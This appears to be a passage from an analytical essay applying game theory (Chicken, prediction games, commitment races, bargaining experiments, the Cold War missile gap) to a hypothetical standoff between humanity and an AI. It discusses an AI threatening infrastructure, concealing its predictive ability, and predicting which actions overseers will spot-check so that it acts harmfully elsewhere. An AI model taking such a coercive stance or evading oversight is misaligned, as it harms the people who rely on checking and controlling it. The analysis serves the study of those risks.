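So far, the AI has known facts about humanity, such as how much a war would harm humanity or whether humanity could concede. Predicting what humanity will do becomes useful to the AI when both sides must choose before either sees the other's choice.

Suppose a government has threatened to cut the power to an AI's data centres at noon, and the AI has threatened to shut down the country's payment systems at the same time. Each can call off its plan, but neither will learn before noon whether the other has done so.

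### The game of Chicken

Game theorists call this kind of standoff Chicken, after a dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In the table, each side's payoffs run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with humanity's listed first.

| | AI yields | AI holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity yields | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Humanity holds firm | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 also fit the earlier bargaining models. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, so each expects 0.3 from fighting. If only one side holds firm, it gets 0.6 of the prize and the other gets 0.4. If both yield, each gets half. These payoffs of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 are evenly spaced, like 4, 3, 2 and 1, so they lead to the same choices.

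Each side wants to hold firm if the other yields, and to yield if the other holds firm. One stable outcome therefore favours humanity and another favours the AI, and the payoffs don't determine which will occur. If each side tossed a coin to decide, neither could do better by choosing differently, but they would collide a quarter of the time and each would receive an average payoff of 2.5.

### The paradox of omniscience

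Suppose the AI can foresee humanity's choice perfectly, and humanity knows this. If the AI foresees that humanity will yield, it will hold firm, and humanity will get 2. If it foresees that humanity will hold firm, it will yield and humanity will get 4, because the AI prefers the 2 it gets from yielding to the 1 it would get from a collision. Humanity should therefore hold firm, which leaves the AI with the lower payoff despite its perfect foresight.

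The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983). He was writing about a contest between a person and an all-knowing being, but the argument requires only an accurate forecast. The paradox is fairly rare, occurring in six of the 78 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties.

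The AI's skill at predicting people harms it only if humanity knows about it, so the AI has a reason to hide it. Humanity also cannot bluff such an opponent. If a government announced that it would hold firm but planned to back down just before the deadline, the AI would foresee that. Humanity therefore benefits from being predictable only if it is really prepared to collide.

The paradox could also work against humanity, because developers can copy an AI and rerun it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can simulate the other to learn its exact choice. If the simulating player gains from running the simulation whatever the result, the outcome of Chicken in which only the simulated player yields is no longer stable. An AI that knew its developers would rehearse the standoff with accurate copies and act on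 the result could hold firm and expect them to yield.

### When the AI's forecasts are sometimes wrong

*Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) gives a method for analysing imperfect forecasts. It assumes that the predictor is right with probability p, greater than one half, and always acts on its forecast. The other side knows p but not the forecast. The paper applies the method to other games, but it also works for Chicken.

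If humanity holds firm, the AI foresees this with probability p and yields. Otherwise the AI wrongly expects humanity to yield, and they collide. Humanity's average payoff is

4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

If humanity yields, a correct forecast makes the AI hold firm and a wrong one makes it yield. Humanity's average payoff is then

2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

Holding firm is better when p is above one half, so any forecast more accurate than a coin toss is enough.

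The result changes if a collision would be a catastrophe for humanity, with a payoff of −10 instead of 1. On the scale of the bargaining models, this is a war that does 1.3 of damage to humanity, more than the whole prize is worth. Holding firm now has an average payoff of 14p − 10, so it is better than yielding only when p is above 13/15, or about 87%.

| Humanity's payoff from a collision | Accuracy above which humanity should hold firm | Chance of a collision just above that accuracy |
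|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| −10 | 87% | 13% |
| −100 | 98% | 2% |

Better forecasting can therefore make a collision more likely before making it less likely. When a collision is worth −10, humanity yields to an AI that is right 80% of the time, so they never collide, but it holds firm against an AI that is right 90% of the time, and they collide one time in ten. The more accurate AI also does worse, averaging 1.9 instead of 3.8.

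Humanity could also misjudge the AI's accuracy. If it thought the AI was right 95% of the time when the true figure was 70%, it would hold firm and average −0.2, whereas yielding would have averaged 2.3. The language model Centaur was 64% accurate in economic games, which is above the lowest threshold in the table but well below the others. Accuracy in a real crisis could be quite different.

The collisions depend on the AI always acting on its forecast. If the AI knew humanity's payoffs, it could work out that humanity would hold firm against a 90% accurate predictor. It would then yield even when it forecast that humanity would yield, which would prevent a collision. Brams and Kilgour allow that only the predicted side may know its own payoffs. Their method therefore best fits an AI that has learned people's habits without understanding what they want.

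Another objection comes from Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice. By the time humanity decides, the AI may have made its forecast and given its orders, and nothing humanity does now can change them. On this view, humanity should consider only how likely the AI is to have yielded. The objection does not apply if the AI waits until humanity has decided and then learns the decision, for example by intercepting an order. It is stronger if the AI relies on old records, because a government with a history of backing down cannot change the forecast by deciding to stand firm now.

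### When prediction leads to cooperation

In Chicken, the AI's foresight helps humanity at the AI's expense. Brams and Kilgour focus mainly on games where accurate prediction helps both sides, such as the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme before the 2015 agreement. Iran's payoff comes first in the table.

| | Israel does not attack | Israel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Iran does not develop nuclear weapons | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
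| Iran develops nuclear weapons | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |

Iran does better by developing weapons whatever Israel does, and Israel's best response is to attack. Iran then gets a payoff of 2 and Israel gets 3, although they would get 3 and 4 if Iran did not develop weapons and Israel did not attack. If Israel can predict Iran's choice with probability p, and attacks only when it predicts weapons, Iran's average payoff is 1 + 2p without weapons and 4 − 2p with them. Iran therefore does better without weapons when p is above three quarters.

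Brams and Kilgour find that in eight of the 57 games where no outcome is best for both players, an accurate enough predictor leads both sides to a cooperative outcome that would otherwise be unstable. In three of the eight, including the Iranian one, the players would otherwise settle on an outcome that is worse for both, and the accuracy threshold is three quarters. In the other five, no pair of definite choices is stable without prediction, and the threshold is one half. These thresholds are calculated by treating the rankings from 1 to 4 as actual payoffs.

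Brams and Kilgour put the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in the second group, although other analysts have treated it as Chicken. They argue that the United States preferred a blockade if it expected the Soviet Union to withdraw, and an air strike only if the missiles stayed. In Chicken, it would have preferred to bomb the missile sites if it expected a withdrawal. They cite Robert Kennedy's remark that an immediate attack would be "a Pearl Harbor in reverse". Given these preferences, the Soviet Union did best to withdraw if the United States could predict the Soviet choice better than chance.

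These cases are weak evidence for the theory. Brams and Kilgour acknowledge that nobody can verify the Cuban rankings, that the Soviet Union was responding to a blockade it could already see, and that economic sanctions were probably a major reason for Iran's decision. A country that monitors nuclear sites and attacks when it detects weapons work is also reacting to a choice rather than predicting it.

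A similar mechanism could help humans trust an AI. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000 savings. Honest management would earn her and the company $25,000 each, but the company could instruct the AI to steal everything. Without a way to check, she keeps her money in the bank.

Suppose she can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and see what it will do. In one equilibrium, she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking, and the company cheads only 7% of the time. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation can benefit both sides whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated side. The result requires that the AI cannot tell a simulation from reality, or at least cannot act on the difference.

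### When being predictable is harmful

Suppose a defender has one team of guards for two equally valuable sites, and an attacker chooses one site to attack. If the defender decides by tossing a coin that the attacker cannot see, the guards stop half of all attacks. If the attacker always predicts the choice correctly, the guards stop none, and if the attacker is right 80% of the time, the guards stop one attack in five.

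Foresight also helps the attacker when the sites differ in value. Suppose one is worth 2 and the other 1. An unpredictable defender should guard the more valuable site two thirds of the time, and loses 2/3 per attack on average. If the attacker always foresees the defender's choice, the defender's best option is to guard the more valuable site every time, which loses 1 per attack.

A developer with too few staff to check everything an AI does has the same problem. If the staff check a random tenth of the AI's actions, a single harmful action has a 10% chance of being checked. If the AI can predict which actions they will check, it can take harmful actions only where they won't.

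Knowing the odds of each choice is much less useful to an attacker than knowing the choice itself. According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), the usual approach to such security problems is to let the defender commit to a random mix of choices. The attacker may know, for example, that each site is guarded half the time, but must not know which sites are guarded today. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that a player who can commit to such a mix before the opponent responds does at least as well as when both choose at the same time.

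Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation reveals even the outcome of a random choice. This would be true of a computer program whose random numbers the simulator could reproduce, but probably not of a government that rolled dice. Humanity could therefore protect itself in the guarding game by choosing at random, as long as it kept the result secret and followed it. If it ignored results it disliked, it would become predictable again.

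### What decides whether being predictable helps

If one side can fully predict the other, the predicted side in effect moves first, in full view of its opponent. This helps the predicted side if it has at least one option to which the opponent's response would leave it better off than if the opponent could not predict it.

| Game | Predicted side's best choice | Predictor's response | Who gains from the prediction |
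|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Hold firm | Yield | The predicted side, if it would otherwise have done worse than 4 |
| Nuclear dispute | Do not develop weapons | Do not attack | Both |
| Guarding two equal sites | Either site | Attack the other | The predictor |

The guarding game is an extreme case because one side's gain is always the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in such games the ability to simulate never hurts the simulator or helps its opponent. In Chicken, both sides want to avoid a collision, so the side being predicted can exploit the predictor's fear of one.

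Prediction can also harm both sides. In another of their examples, two people could each earn 100 from starting a business together. One would keep her share in a password-protected account. If her partner can simulate her choosing the password, he will steal the money, so she turns down the business and both earn nothing. Humans might likewise refuse a profitable deal with an AI that could predict their security measures.

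A conflict between humanity and an AI could include several of these games at once. Being predictable might help humanity in a public standoff over electricity but hurt it in a hidden contest over which computers to inspect. Humanity would therefore want the AI to predict whether humans will back down, but not which computers they will inspect.

### When the AI commits to ignore its forecast

The AI could escape the paradox by committing in advance to hold firm whatever it foresees. If humanity learned of this in time, it would do best to yield, and the AI would get 4. In the drivers' version, one driver makes this commitment by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the other watches.

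But humanity could try to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences can get into a race to commit. Such an agent will threaten anyone who might give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat, so the first to commit can largely control the other. "First" here means before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. An agent that studies its opponent may discover a commitment that it then has to accept, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought enough.

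The danger is that both sides commit without knowing that the other has. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each alter themselves to punish bullying. They have slightly different ideas of which demands are fair, and when they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

One objection is that capable systems would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that each would still gain from committing early, even though they would all be better off if they all waited. People seldom make such devastating commitments, but an AI might be able to make them by changing its own code. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists fixing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as a form of credible commitment. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

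*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that a superintelligent AI could avoid a commitment race by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

An opaque AI has a disadvantage in this race to commit. If humanity bound itself by law to hold firm, the AI could read the law on the day it passed, but humanity might be unable to tell from the AI's weights whether the AI had bound itself too.

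Suppose humanity thinks there is a probability c that the AI has bound itself to hold firm, and that otherwise the AI predicts humanity's choice perfectly and acts on the prediction. If humanity yields, it gets 2 whether or not the AI is bound. If humanity holds firm, it gets 4 from an AI that is free to yield and collides with one that isn't. Holding firm is better for humanity when c is below two thirds if a collision is worth 1, and when c is below one seventh if a collision is worth −10. At c = 0.1, humanity holds firm in both cases, and one standoff in ten ends in a collision. An obstinate AI would have the same effect as one that had bound itself.

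### When the two sides can move again

Brams proposes a different way out of the paradox, the theory of moves, which lets players keep changing their choices after the first outcome. An AI that had yielded could switch to holding firm, which would put both sides in a collision, and then wait for humanity to yield. Humanity therefore could not count on keeping its payoff of 4.

In *Game theory and omniscience* (2023), the philosopher Jeff Jordan argues, against Brams, that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where the players' choices together settle the outcome and nobody can move again. Much of the dispute may therefore depend on whether changing the rules counts as resolving the paradox.

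It matters whether humanity and an AI could survive a collision and then reverse it. A government can restore electricity, and an AI can restart a payment system. If neither side did so at once, the standoff would become a contest over which could hold out longer. A large attack with biological weapons could not be reversed, so Jordan's conclusion would apply.

### Whether humanity can hold firm as one

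The argument for holding firm also assumes that humanity makes a single choice. Brams and Kilgour acknowledge that treating each superpower as a single actor in 1962 was a simplification. Treating all of humanity as a single actor is a much larger simplification.

Suppose five governments supply an AI with electricity, and any one of them could keep it running alone. If each would hold firm with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all five would hold firm only 59% of the time. An AI with perfect foresight would yield in those cases and hold firm in the rest. There would be no collisions, but humanity's average payoff would be about 3.2 instead of 4.

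Division could also make humanity harder to predict. If the decision depended on a close vote or on which minister was in the room, even a very capable AI might do little better than guess. If a collision would be catastrophic, it would then be a mistake for humanity to hold firm, because the AI would too often wrongly expect it to yield.

The five governments could try to solve both problems with an automatic system that cut the power at noon unless the AI had already yielded. They would no longer need to agree at the last minute, and the AI could easily predict what would happen. But if the AI failed to yield because it misunderstood the system or doubted that it worked, the system would still cut the power.

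## Strikes and lawsuits in which only one side knows the facts

Economists have applied the same models to wage talks and lawsuits, where researchers can test them in ways they can't with a war between humanity and an AI. One-sided private information is common in both, and researchers can sometimes measure it. They can also create it in a laboratory by deciding what each player knows.

In wage talks, a firm usually knows more about its future profits than the union does, and a strike takes the place of war. A very profitable firm loses a lot of income during a strike, so it would rather pay a high wage. A less profitable firm loses less and can hold out for a lower wage. It therefore corresponds to the strong AI, and a profitable firm has a reason to imitate it. The firm's profitability doesn't affect what the workers live on during a strike, so strikes resemble the case where the AI's secret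 is how much it would lose in a war (private values).

In a lawsuit, one side may know better than the other how strong the case is. For example, a doctor may know that she made a mistake, while the patient can only suspect it. A trial takes the place of war. Lawsuits resemble the running example because the strength of the case affects what both sides can expect from the court (common values).

### Dividing a sum that only one player knows

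In *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information* (1991), Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher asked pairs of people to divide a sum of money. One player knew the sum, while the other knew only the two possible sums and their odds. The players could send each other any messages they liked, and a failure to agree counted as a strike.

Suppose the sum is equally likely to be $2 or $6. If the uninformed player could make a single final demand, asking for $2 would bring in $2 for certain, and asking for $6 would bring in $3 on average. The gamble is better, and under the theory strikes can then occur when the sum is small. If the sum is equally likely to be $4 or $6, asking for $6 still brings in $3 on average, but asking for $4 brings in $4 for certain, so there should be no strikes. Humanity makes the same comparison when it chooses between a low offer and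 a safe one.

Forsythe and colleagues compared treatments of both kinds and found that this condition did much to explain when strikes occurred. Nobody in their experiment could dictate a final offer, so the result suggests that the gamble matters in ordinary back-and-forth bargaining too. The players differed widely in generosity and in their attitudes to risk, but the main conclusions still seemed to hold.

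In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019) had pairs of players bargain over a sum that only one of them knew. The sum was a whole number of dollars from $1 to $6, each equally likely. The 110 participants, recruited at two Californian universities, each played 120 rounds with changing partners. In each round, the two players had ten seconds to agree on the uninformed player's share by moving markers on a screen. If they failed, both got nothing.

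| Sum to divide | $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | $6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds without a deal | 58% | 52% | 46% | 31% | 27% | 19% |
| Predicted, if players put avoiding failure first | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Predicted, if players always split equally | 71% | 57% | 43% | 29% | 14% | 0% |
| Uninformed player's average share when there was a deal | $0.63 | $1.05 | $1.44 | $1.77 | $1.93 | $2.13 |

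Negotiations failed less often as the sum grew, as the theory predicts under any rules of negotiation. An informed player with $6 to divide would like to claim that there is only $1. The claim can be believable only if making it risks a failed negotiation, and a player who could lose $6 has more reason to avoid that risk than one who could lose $1. Banks proved that the same pattern holds for war.

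The failure rates were closer to the equal-split prediction than to the other prediction. Equal splits were the most common deals for sums up to $4. For $5 and $6, the uninformed player most often got $2, although about a fifth of these deals were equal splits. People who held a large sum often received an information rent, because their partners could not tell how much half would be. People who held $1 kept 37 cents of it on average when they reached a deal, because they could not prove how little there was.

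Many of these failures were avoidable. If every pair had given the uninformed player $1 in every round, uninformed players would have averaged $1, about the same as their actual average of $0.98. Informed players would have averaged $2.50 instead of about $1.40, although those with only $1 would have kept nothing. But an uninformed player who could make a single final demand would have asked for $3 or $4 and averaged $2, so a flat $1 might not have seemed attractive.

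More than half of the deals came in the last two seconds. Making offers quickly did not bring the almost immediate agreement that the Coase conjecture predicts, but this was not a direct test of the conjecture because players lost nothing by waiting until the deadline. A statistical model that used the early course of the bargaining predicted failures to reach a deal about as accurately as one that used the size of the sum.

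Private information cannot explain every failure to agree. In *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, Sopher (1990) had people divide a shrinking sum when neither side had private information. They still failed to agree frequently, and the failures did not disappear with practice. Camerer and colleagues describe older experiments in which 10% to 20% of pairs failed to agree although theory predicted no failures. Many of those players were bargaining over points that were worth more money to one of them, and each side favoured either equal points or equal money, depending on which suited it. The 19% failure rate for $6 may therefore have little to do with private information.

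### Changing who makes the final offer

In the running example, when q is below one half, war is half as likely when the informed AI makes the demand as when humanity makes the offer. Pecorino and Van Boening (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Signaling and Screening Models of Litigation*, compared the two arrangements in a laboratory version of a lawsuit, changing only which side made the final offer. Disputes were about equally common in both. Making the offer raised a player's payoff, but by much less than the theory predicts.

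A later experiment with a similar design, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024), shows where the theory goes wrong. Claims went to an arbitrator if the two sides could not settle. In the version most like a trial, 70 students took part in 525 negotiations. One third of claims were strong, with an average award of $3.75, and the rest were weak, with an average award of $1.75. Only the claimant knew whether a claim was strong or weak. Arbitration cost each side $0.75, so a claimant could expect to net $3 from it with a strong claim and $1 with a weak one.

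The uninformed payer made a single offer. The difference between the types (D) was $2 and the total cost of a dispute (C) was $1.50, so the rule D/(D + C) gives a threshold of 57% strong claims. Only 33% of claims were strong, so the payer should have gambled on offering $1.

| | Theory | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes, all claims | 33% | 41% |
| Disputes, strong claims | 100% | 86% |
| Disputes, weak claims | 0% | 23% |
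| Payer's average cost | $2.17 | $2.98 |
| Strong claimant's average payoff | $3.00 | $2.98 |
| Weak claimant's average payoff | $1.00 | $2.10 |

About two thirds of offers were between $1 and $2.50, which only a weak claimant should accept, so most payers gambled. Strong claimants also went to arbitration much more often than weak ones. But payers usually offered well above the minimum, and weak claimants still refused 26% of offers in this range. Weak claimants received about twice the payoff the theory predicts, and payers gained almost nothing from gambling. Their average cost was $2.98, compared with $3 if they had always made the safe offer and everyone had accepted it.

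Strong claimants refused 18 of the 27 offers they received between $3 and $4.50, even though all of these were worth at least as much to them as arbitration. Dorobiala and colleagues point out that a dislike of risk can't explain these refusals, because it would make people more willing to settle. The refusals look more like a fight over who should benefit from avoiding the dispute.

Pecorino, Solomon and Van Boening (2025), in *Dispute Resolution in the Signaling Model*, repeated the experiment with the informed claimant making the demand. The gaps between the dispute rates under their three arbitration rules imply a rate of roughly 35% under the trial-like rule. With these payoffs, the theory predicts 19% when the claimant makes the demand and 33% when the payer makes the offer. Disputes were somewhat less common in this pair of experiments when the informed side made the proposal, but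 the difference was about 6 percentage points instead of the predicted 14. Together with the equal rates in the 2018 experiment, this gives only weak support to the idea that war would be much less likely if the AI made the proposals.

Complicated rules made disputes more common. Under one rule, each side submits a figure after settlement talks fail, and the arbitrator must pick one. A weak claimant who refuses to settle benefits from being mistaken for a strong one, because the payer submits a higher figure. The payer therefore has to offer a weak claimant at least $1.80, instead of $1, to settle. Many payers did not realise this, and 35% of their offers were too low. The dispute rate was 56%, although the theory predicts 33%, the same as for the trial-like rule. Humanity could make a similar mistake if it had to work out what an AI expected to happen after the AI refused an offer.

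These experiments had people on both sides. If humanity makes the offer, an AI decides whether to refuse it, and nobody knows whether an AI would turn down a profitable deal because it seemed unfair. If the AI makes the demand, people decide whether to refuse it, and people in these experiments often rejected offers that were better for them than a dispute.

### Talk and proof

*An Empirical Analysis of Bargaining with Voluntary Transmission of Private Information* (Pecorino and Van Boening, 2004) reports an experiment in which plaintiffs could tell defendants how strong their cases were. When the information was credible and free to send, plaintiffs with strong cases tended to reveal it, and they had significantly fewer disputes. When plaintiffs could say anything, the messages had some influence on defendants, but plaintiffs with strong cases had as many disputes as when they could send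 no messages. This fits Fearon's argument that words alone cannot prevent a war that private information would cause.

*Costly Voluntary Disclosure in a Signaling Game* (Pecorino and Van Boening, 2019) reports a later experiment in which the informed plaintiff made the demand and could pay to reveal the strength of the case. The theory predicts that all strong plaintiffs will pay to reveal it and all weak ones will stay silent. In the experiment, 67% of strong plaintiffs revealed it and 75% of weak ones stayed silent. The dispute rate was 50 percentage points lower for strong plaintiffs who revealed the strength of their case than for those who did not.

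Proof therefore worked well for the plaintiffs who used it, but silence was a less reliable sign of weakness than it should have been. If half of all plaintiffs were strong and plaintiffs behaved as these players did, about 31% of the silent ones would be strong, whereas the theory predicts none. If humanity assumed that a silent AI was weak, it would be wrong almost a third of the time.

Pecorino and Van Boening explain that defendants would not let a plaintiff who had revealed a strong case take the whole benefit of settling, so plaintiffs had less reason to pay for proof than the theory assumes. A strong AI might likewise decide that proof was not worth providing if it expected people to resist a demand for 0.7 even when they knew it was strong.

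### Strikes in American industry

Tracy (1986), in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, examined 1,319 contract negotiations in US manufacturing between 1973 and 1977, of which 15% involved a strike. Tracy could not observe how unsure each union was about the firm's profits, so he used the volatility of the firm's share price as a proxy. He separated movements that followed the whole stock market from those specific to the firm. Firms probably know no more than unions about the national economy, but they may know more about their own prospects. If one-sided information causes strikes, firm-specific volatility should affect them more than market-wide volatility does.

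Tracy found that strikes were about 2.5 percentage points more likely at firms where firm-specific uncertainty was one standard deviation higher. The effect of market-wide uncertainty was half as large and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When Tracy compared only firms in the same industry, the firm-specific effect fell to 1.8 points. These results agree with the prediction that a wider gap between the possible types makes conflict more likely. But the test is indirect, because Tracy inferred investors' uncertainty from share prices and had to assume that the firms knew beforehand some of what investors did not.

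The evidence is mixed on whether strikes are rarer when both sides have more to lose. Strikes were less common in industries with more experienced workers, whose skills would be harder to replace, but this result largely disappeared when Tracy measured experience in a smaller survey. Strikes were slightly more common in industries dominated by a few large firms, although the theory predicts fewer strikes there because such firms should have more profit to share with their workers.

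Most disputes never become strikes. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, studied 5,002 negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Workers went on strike in 10% of them and held out in another 47%, meaning they kept working under the expired contract while talks continued. During a holdout, workers can still put pressure on a firm by doing only what the contract requires.

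In Cramton and Tracy's model, a firm shows that it is less profitable by waiting to settle. Each type of firm waits as long in a holdout, when work continues at the old wage, as in a strike, even if a strike is a hundred times as costly. This is because a day of holdout costs the firm less but also lowers the eventual wage by less, in the same proportion. Since the union learns as much from a holdout, it should strike only when the old wage is so low that the prospect of a better deal outweighs the extra losses. This fits the finding in several earlier studies that strikes become more common after inflation has eroded wages.

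The model predicts disputes in 52% of negotiations, lasting 32 days on average, when the union's uncertainty is set to a single value chosen to fit the data. The actual rate was 57%, and the median dispute lasted 37 days. But the model cannot produce a dispute rate below 50%, so it cannot match the 43% rate in utilities. It also implies that wages fall as a strike goes on. Cramton and Tracy cite one study that found this in the United States and another that found no such fall in Canada.

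Humanity might have something like a holdout if it could restrict an AI's computing power while talks continued. If the model carries over, this would reveal as much as open war would about what the AI would lose in a conflict, with much less destruction. This holds only if the restrictions harm different types of AI in the same proportions as a war would. They might not, because an AI that was very vulnerable to losing computing power might not be vulnerable in a war at all.

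### Whether trials come from secrets or from disagreement

Two parties can also end up at trial because they honestly disagree about who will win. *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* (Waldfogel, 1998) tested this explanation against one-sided information. If one side knows the strength of the case, it should go to trial only when it expects to win. As trials become rarer, plaintiffs should win either nearly all of them or hardly any, depending on which side is informed. If trials result from honest disagreement, the cases that reach trial should mostly be close, and plaintiffs should win about half.

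Waldfogel found that trials fit honest disagreement better than one-sided information. But in cases that courts decided before trial, one side won much more often than the other, which suggests that one-sided information matters early in a lawsuit. Settlements and early rulings then remove the likely winners and losers, leaving mainly uncertain cases for trial.

The wider evidence is more mixed. Klerman and Lee report in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that nearly all studies find that plaintiffs' success rates at trial differ from 50%, although many of these studies could not properly test the 50% prediction. They consider a study of medical malpractice perhaps the best direct evidence on which cases settle. Experts reviewed the claim files and found that 10% of claims involving a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of claims without one. One-sided information would produce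 this pattern if doctors knew whether they had made a mistake and settled when they had. But a study of New York City cases found almost no difference in value between cases that settled and cases that went to trial.

Waldfogel's result gives some support to Goldstein, who expects war between humans and AI to come from disagreement about who would win. But litigants have months of legal procedure to learn about each other's cases, and courts can order them to hand over evidence. An AI would face no such order once it was beyond human control, so one-sided information might last longer than in a lawsuit.

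### What does not carry over

Players in these experiments risked at most a few dollars per round. Rejecting an unfair offer is easy when it costs 50 cents, and people might accept much worse terms to avoid a war. They might also be angrier about those terms. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

The players also had practice, which humanity and an AI would lack in a first conflict. In Pecorino and Van Boening's 2018 experiment, behaviour that the theory could not explain was more common when the informed side made the offer, and it became rarer in later rounds, so the early rounds may be the better guide to a first conflict. The experimenters also told players the odds of each type, whereas humanity would have to estimate q, and the two sides might not agree on it.

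Courts enforce legal settlements, and US labour law keeps the old contract in force during a holdout. A plaintiff who settles for a low sum can rely on receiving it, even though accepting reveals that the case was weak. An AI that accepted a low offer would have no such protection against a later cut in its share. Unions and firms face part of this problem too, because they will negotiate again when the contract ends. Cramton and Tracy acknowledge that their analysis leaves this out.

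A lawsuit or strike also seldom changes the balance of power as quickly as a growing AI might. The strength of a legal case depends mostly on past events. A firm and its workers usually still need each other after a strike, and Tracy assumes that a union does not want to bankrupt the firm. If an AI did not need humanity to survive, or expected to be much stronger within months, it would have less reason to settle than any firm or plaintiff in these studies.

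## Open and closed states in international crises

States have few courts to enforce their deals, unlike firms and litigants, and some states hide far more than others. Between 1955 and 1961, the United States debated its weapons in Congress and the newspapers, while the Soviet Union kept nearly everything about its weapons secret. Their rivalry in those years is probably the closest historical parallel to a transparent humanity facing an opaque AI.

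### What each superpower could see

Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA, describes how little Americans could learn about the Soviet Union. The government closed most of the country to Westerners, and the secret police punished citizens who spoke to them. For most of the 1950s, Western intelligence agencies had no spies with access to the Soviet missile programme. They relied on émigrés, who knew little about current work, and on radar and intercepted signals from test flights.

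Soviet officials could read American budgets, congressional hearings and newspapers, but this public record could mislead them. The press covered failed American missile launches and pessimism about the programme. According to Bird and Bird, this coverage hid the fact that several of the missiles would succeed.

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the proposal, known as Open Skies, as a cover for spying. The Soviet Union would have gained less from the exchange, because it could already learn much about American installations from public sources. Its refusal did not show whether it was strong or weak, because a weak state might want to hide its weakness and a strong one the location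 of its bases.

### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States. Six weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. These achievements were hard to fake, but they showed only that the country could build such rockets, not how many it had. Khrushchev encouraged Americans to believe it had many. In February 1959, he announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this.

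Many Americans came to believe that their country was falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles, and called this the missile gap. But the first Soviet ICBM was too unwieldy to be a practical weapon, and the Soviet Union deployed it at only one base. Historians usually put the number of launchers there at four.

| Who made the estimate, and when | Soviet ICBMs around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, 1960 | about 200 |
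| US Army and Navy, 1960 | about 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| US Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |

(The 1960 figures count missiles and the 1961 figures count launchers.)

By Fearon's argument, Americans should have ignored the Soviet boasts, because a weak state could have made them just as easily. But the successful tests made the boasts more plausible, and some Americans had their own reasons to believe them. Bird and Bird point out that the highest estimates came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. Opposition politicians used leaked estimates to attack Eisenhower. Soviet secrecy left room for a wide range of guesses, but the American services disagreed mainly because they read the same thin evidence differently.

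### What the photographs changed

From 1956, the United States flew U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission. The planes photographed the missile test sites but not most of the places where the Soviet Union might have deployed missiles. One photograph can prove that a missile site exists, but analysts have to look almost everywhere to show that there are very few. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the missile gap controversy because of Soviet protests and hopes for an arms agreement.

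In August 1960, on its fourteenth attempt, the CIA's Corona satellite programme produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. But a memorandum of 6 September 1961 in the State Department's published records shows that American estimates of Soviet missile launchers still ranged from "a few" to 125.

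Later that month, the intelligence agencies agreed on an estimate of 10 to 25, with only the Air Force dissenting. According to their report, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they thought they had good coverage of only just over half of the areas where ICBM sites were most likely. Of the five confirmed or possible sites they had found, two were in places they had never suspected.

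The new evidence supported their earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. The Soviet Union had therefore greatly exaggerated its strength against the United States, but not against America's allies. The running example can't represent this difference because it uses a single number for strength.

### Who conceded, and whether secrecy raised the danger

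In the running example's terms, the Soviet Union resembled a weak type whose opponent thought it was probably strong. It should have received an information rent, but one is hard to find. In November 1958, Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms for Germany and Berlin. The NATO countries jointly refused, and he let the deadline pass.

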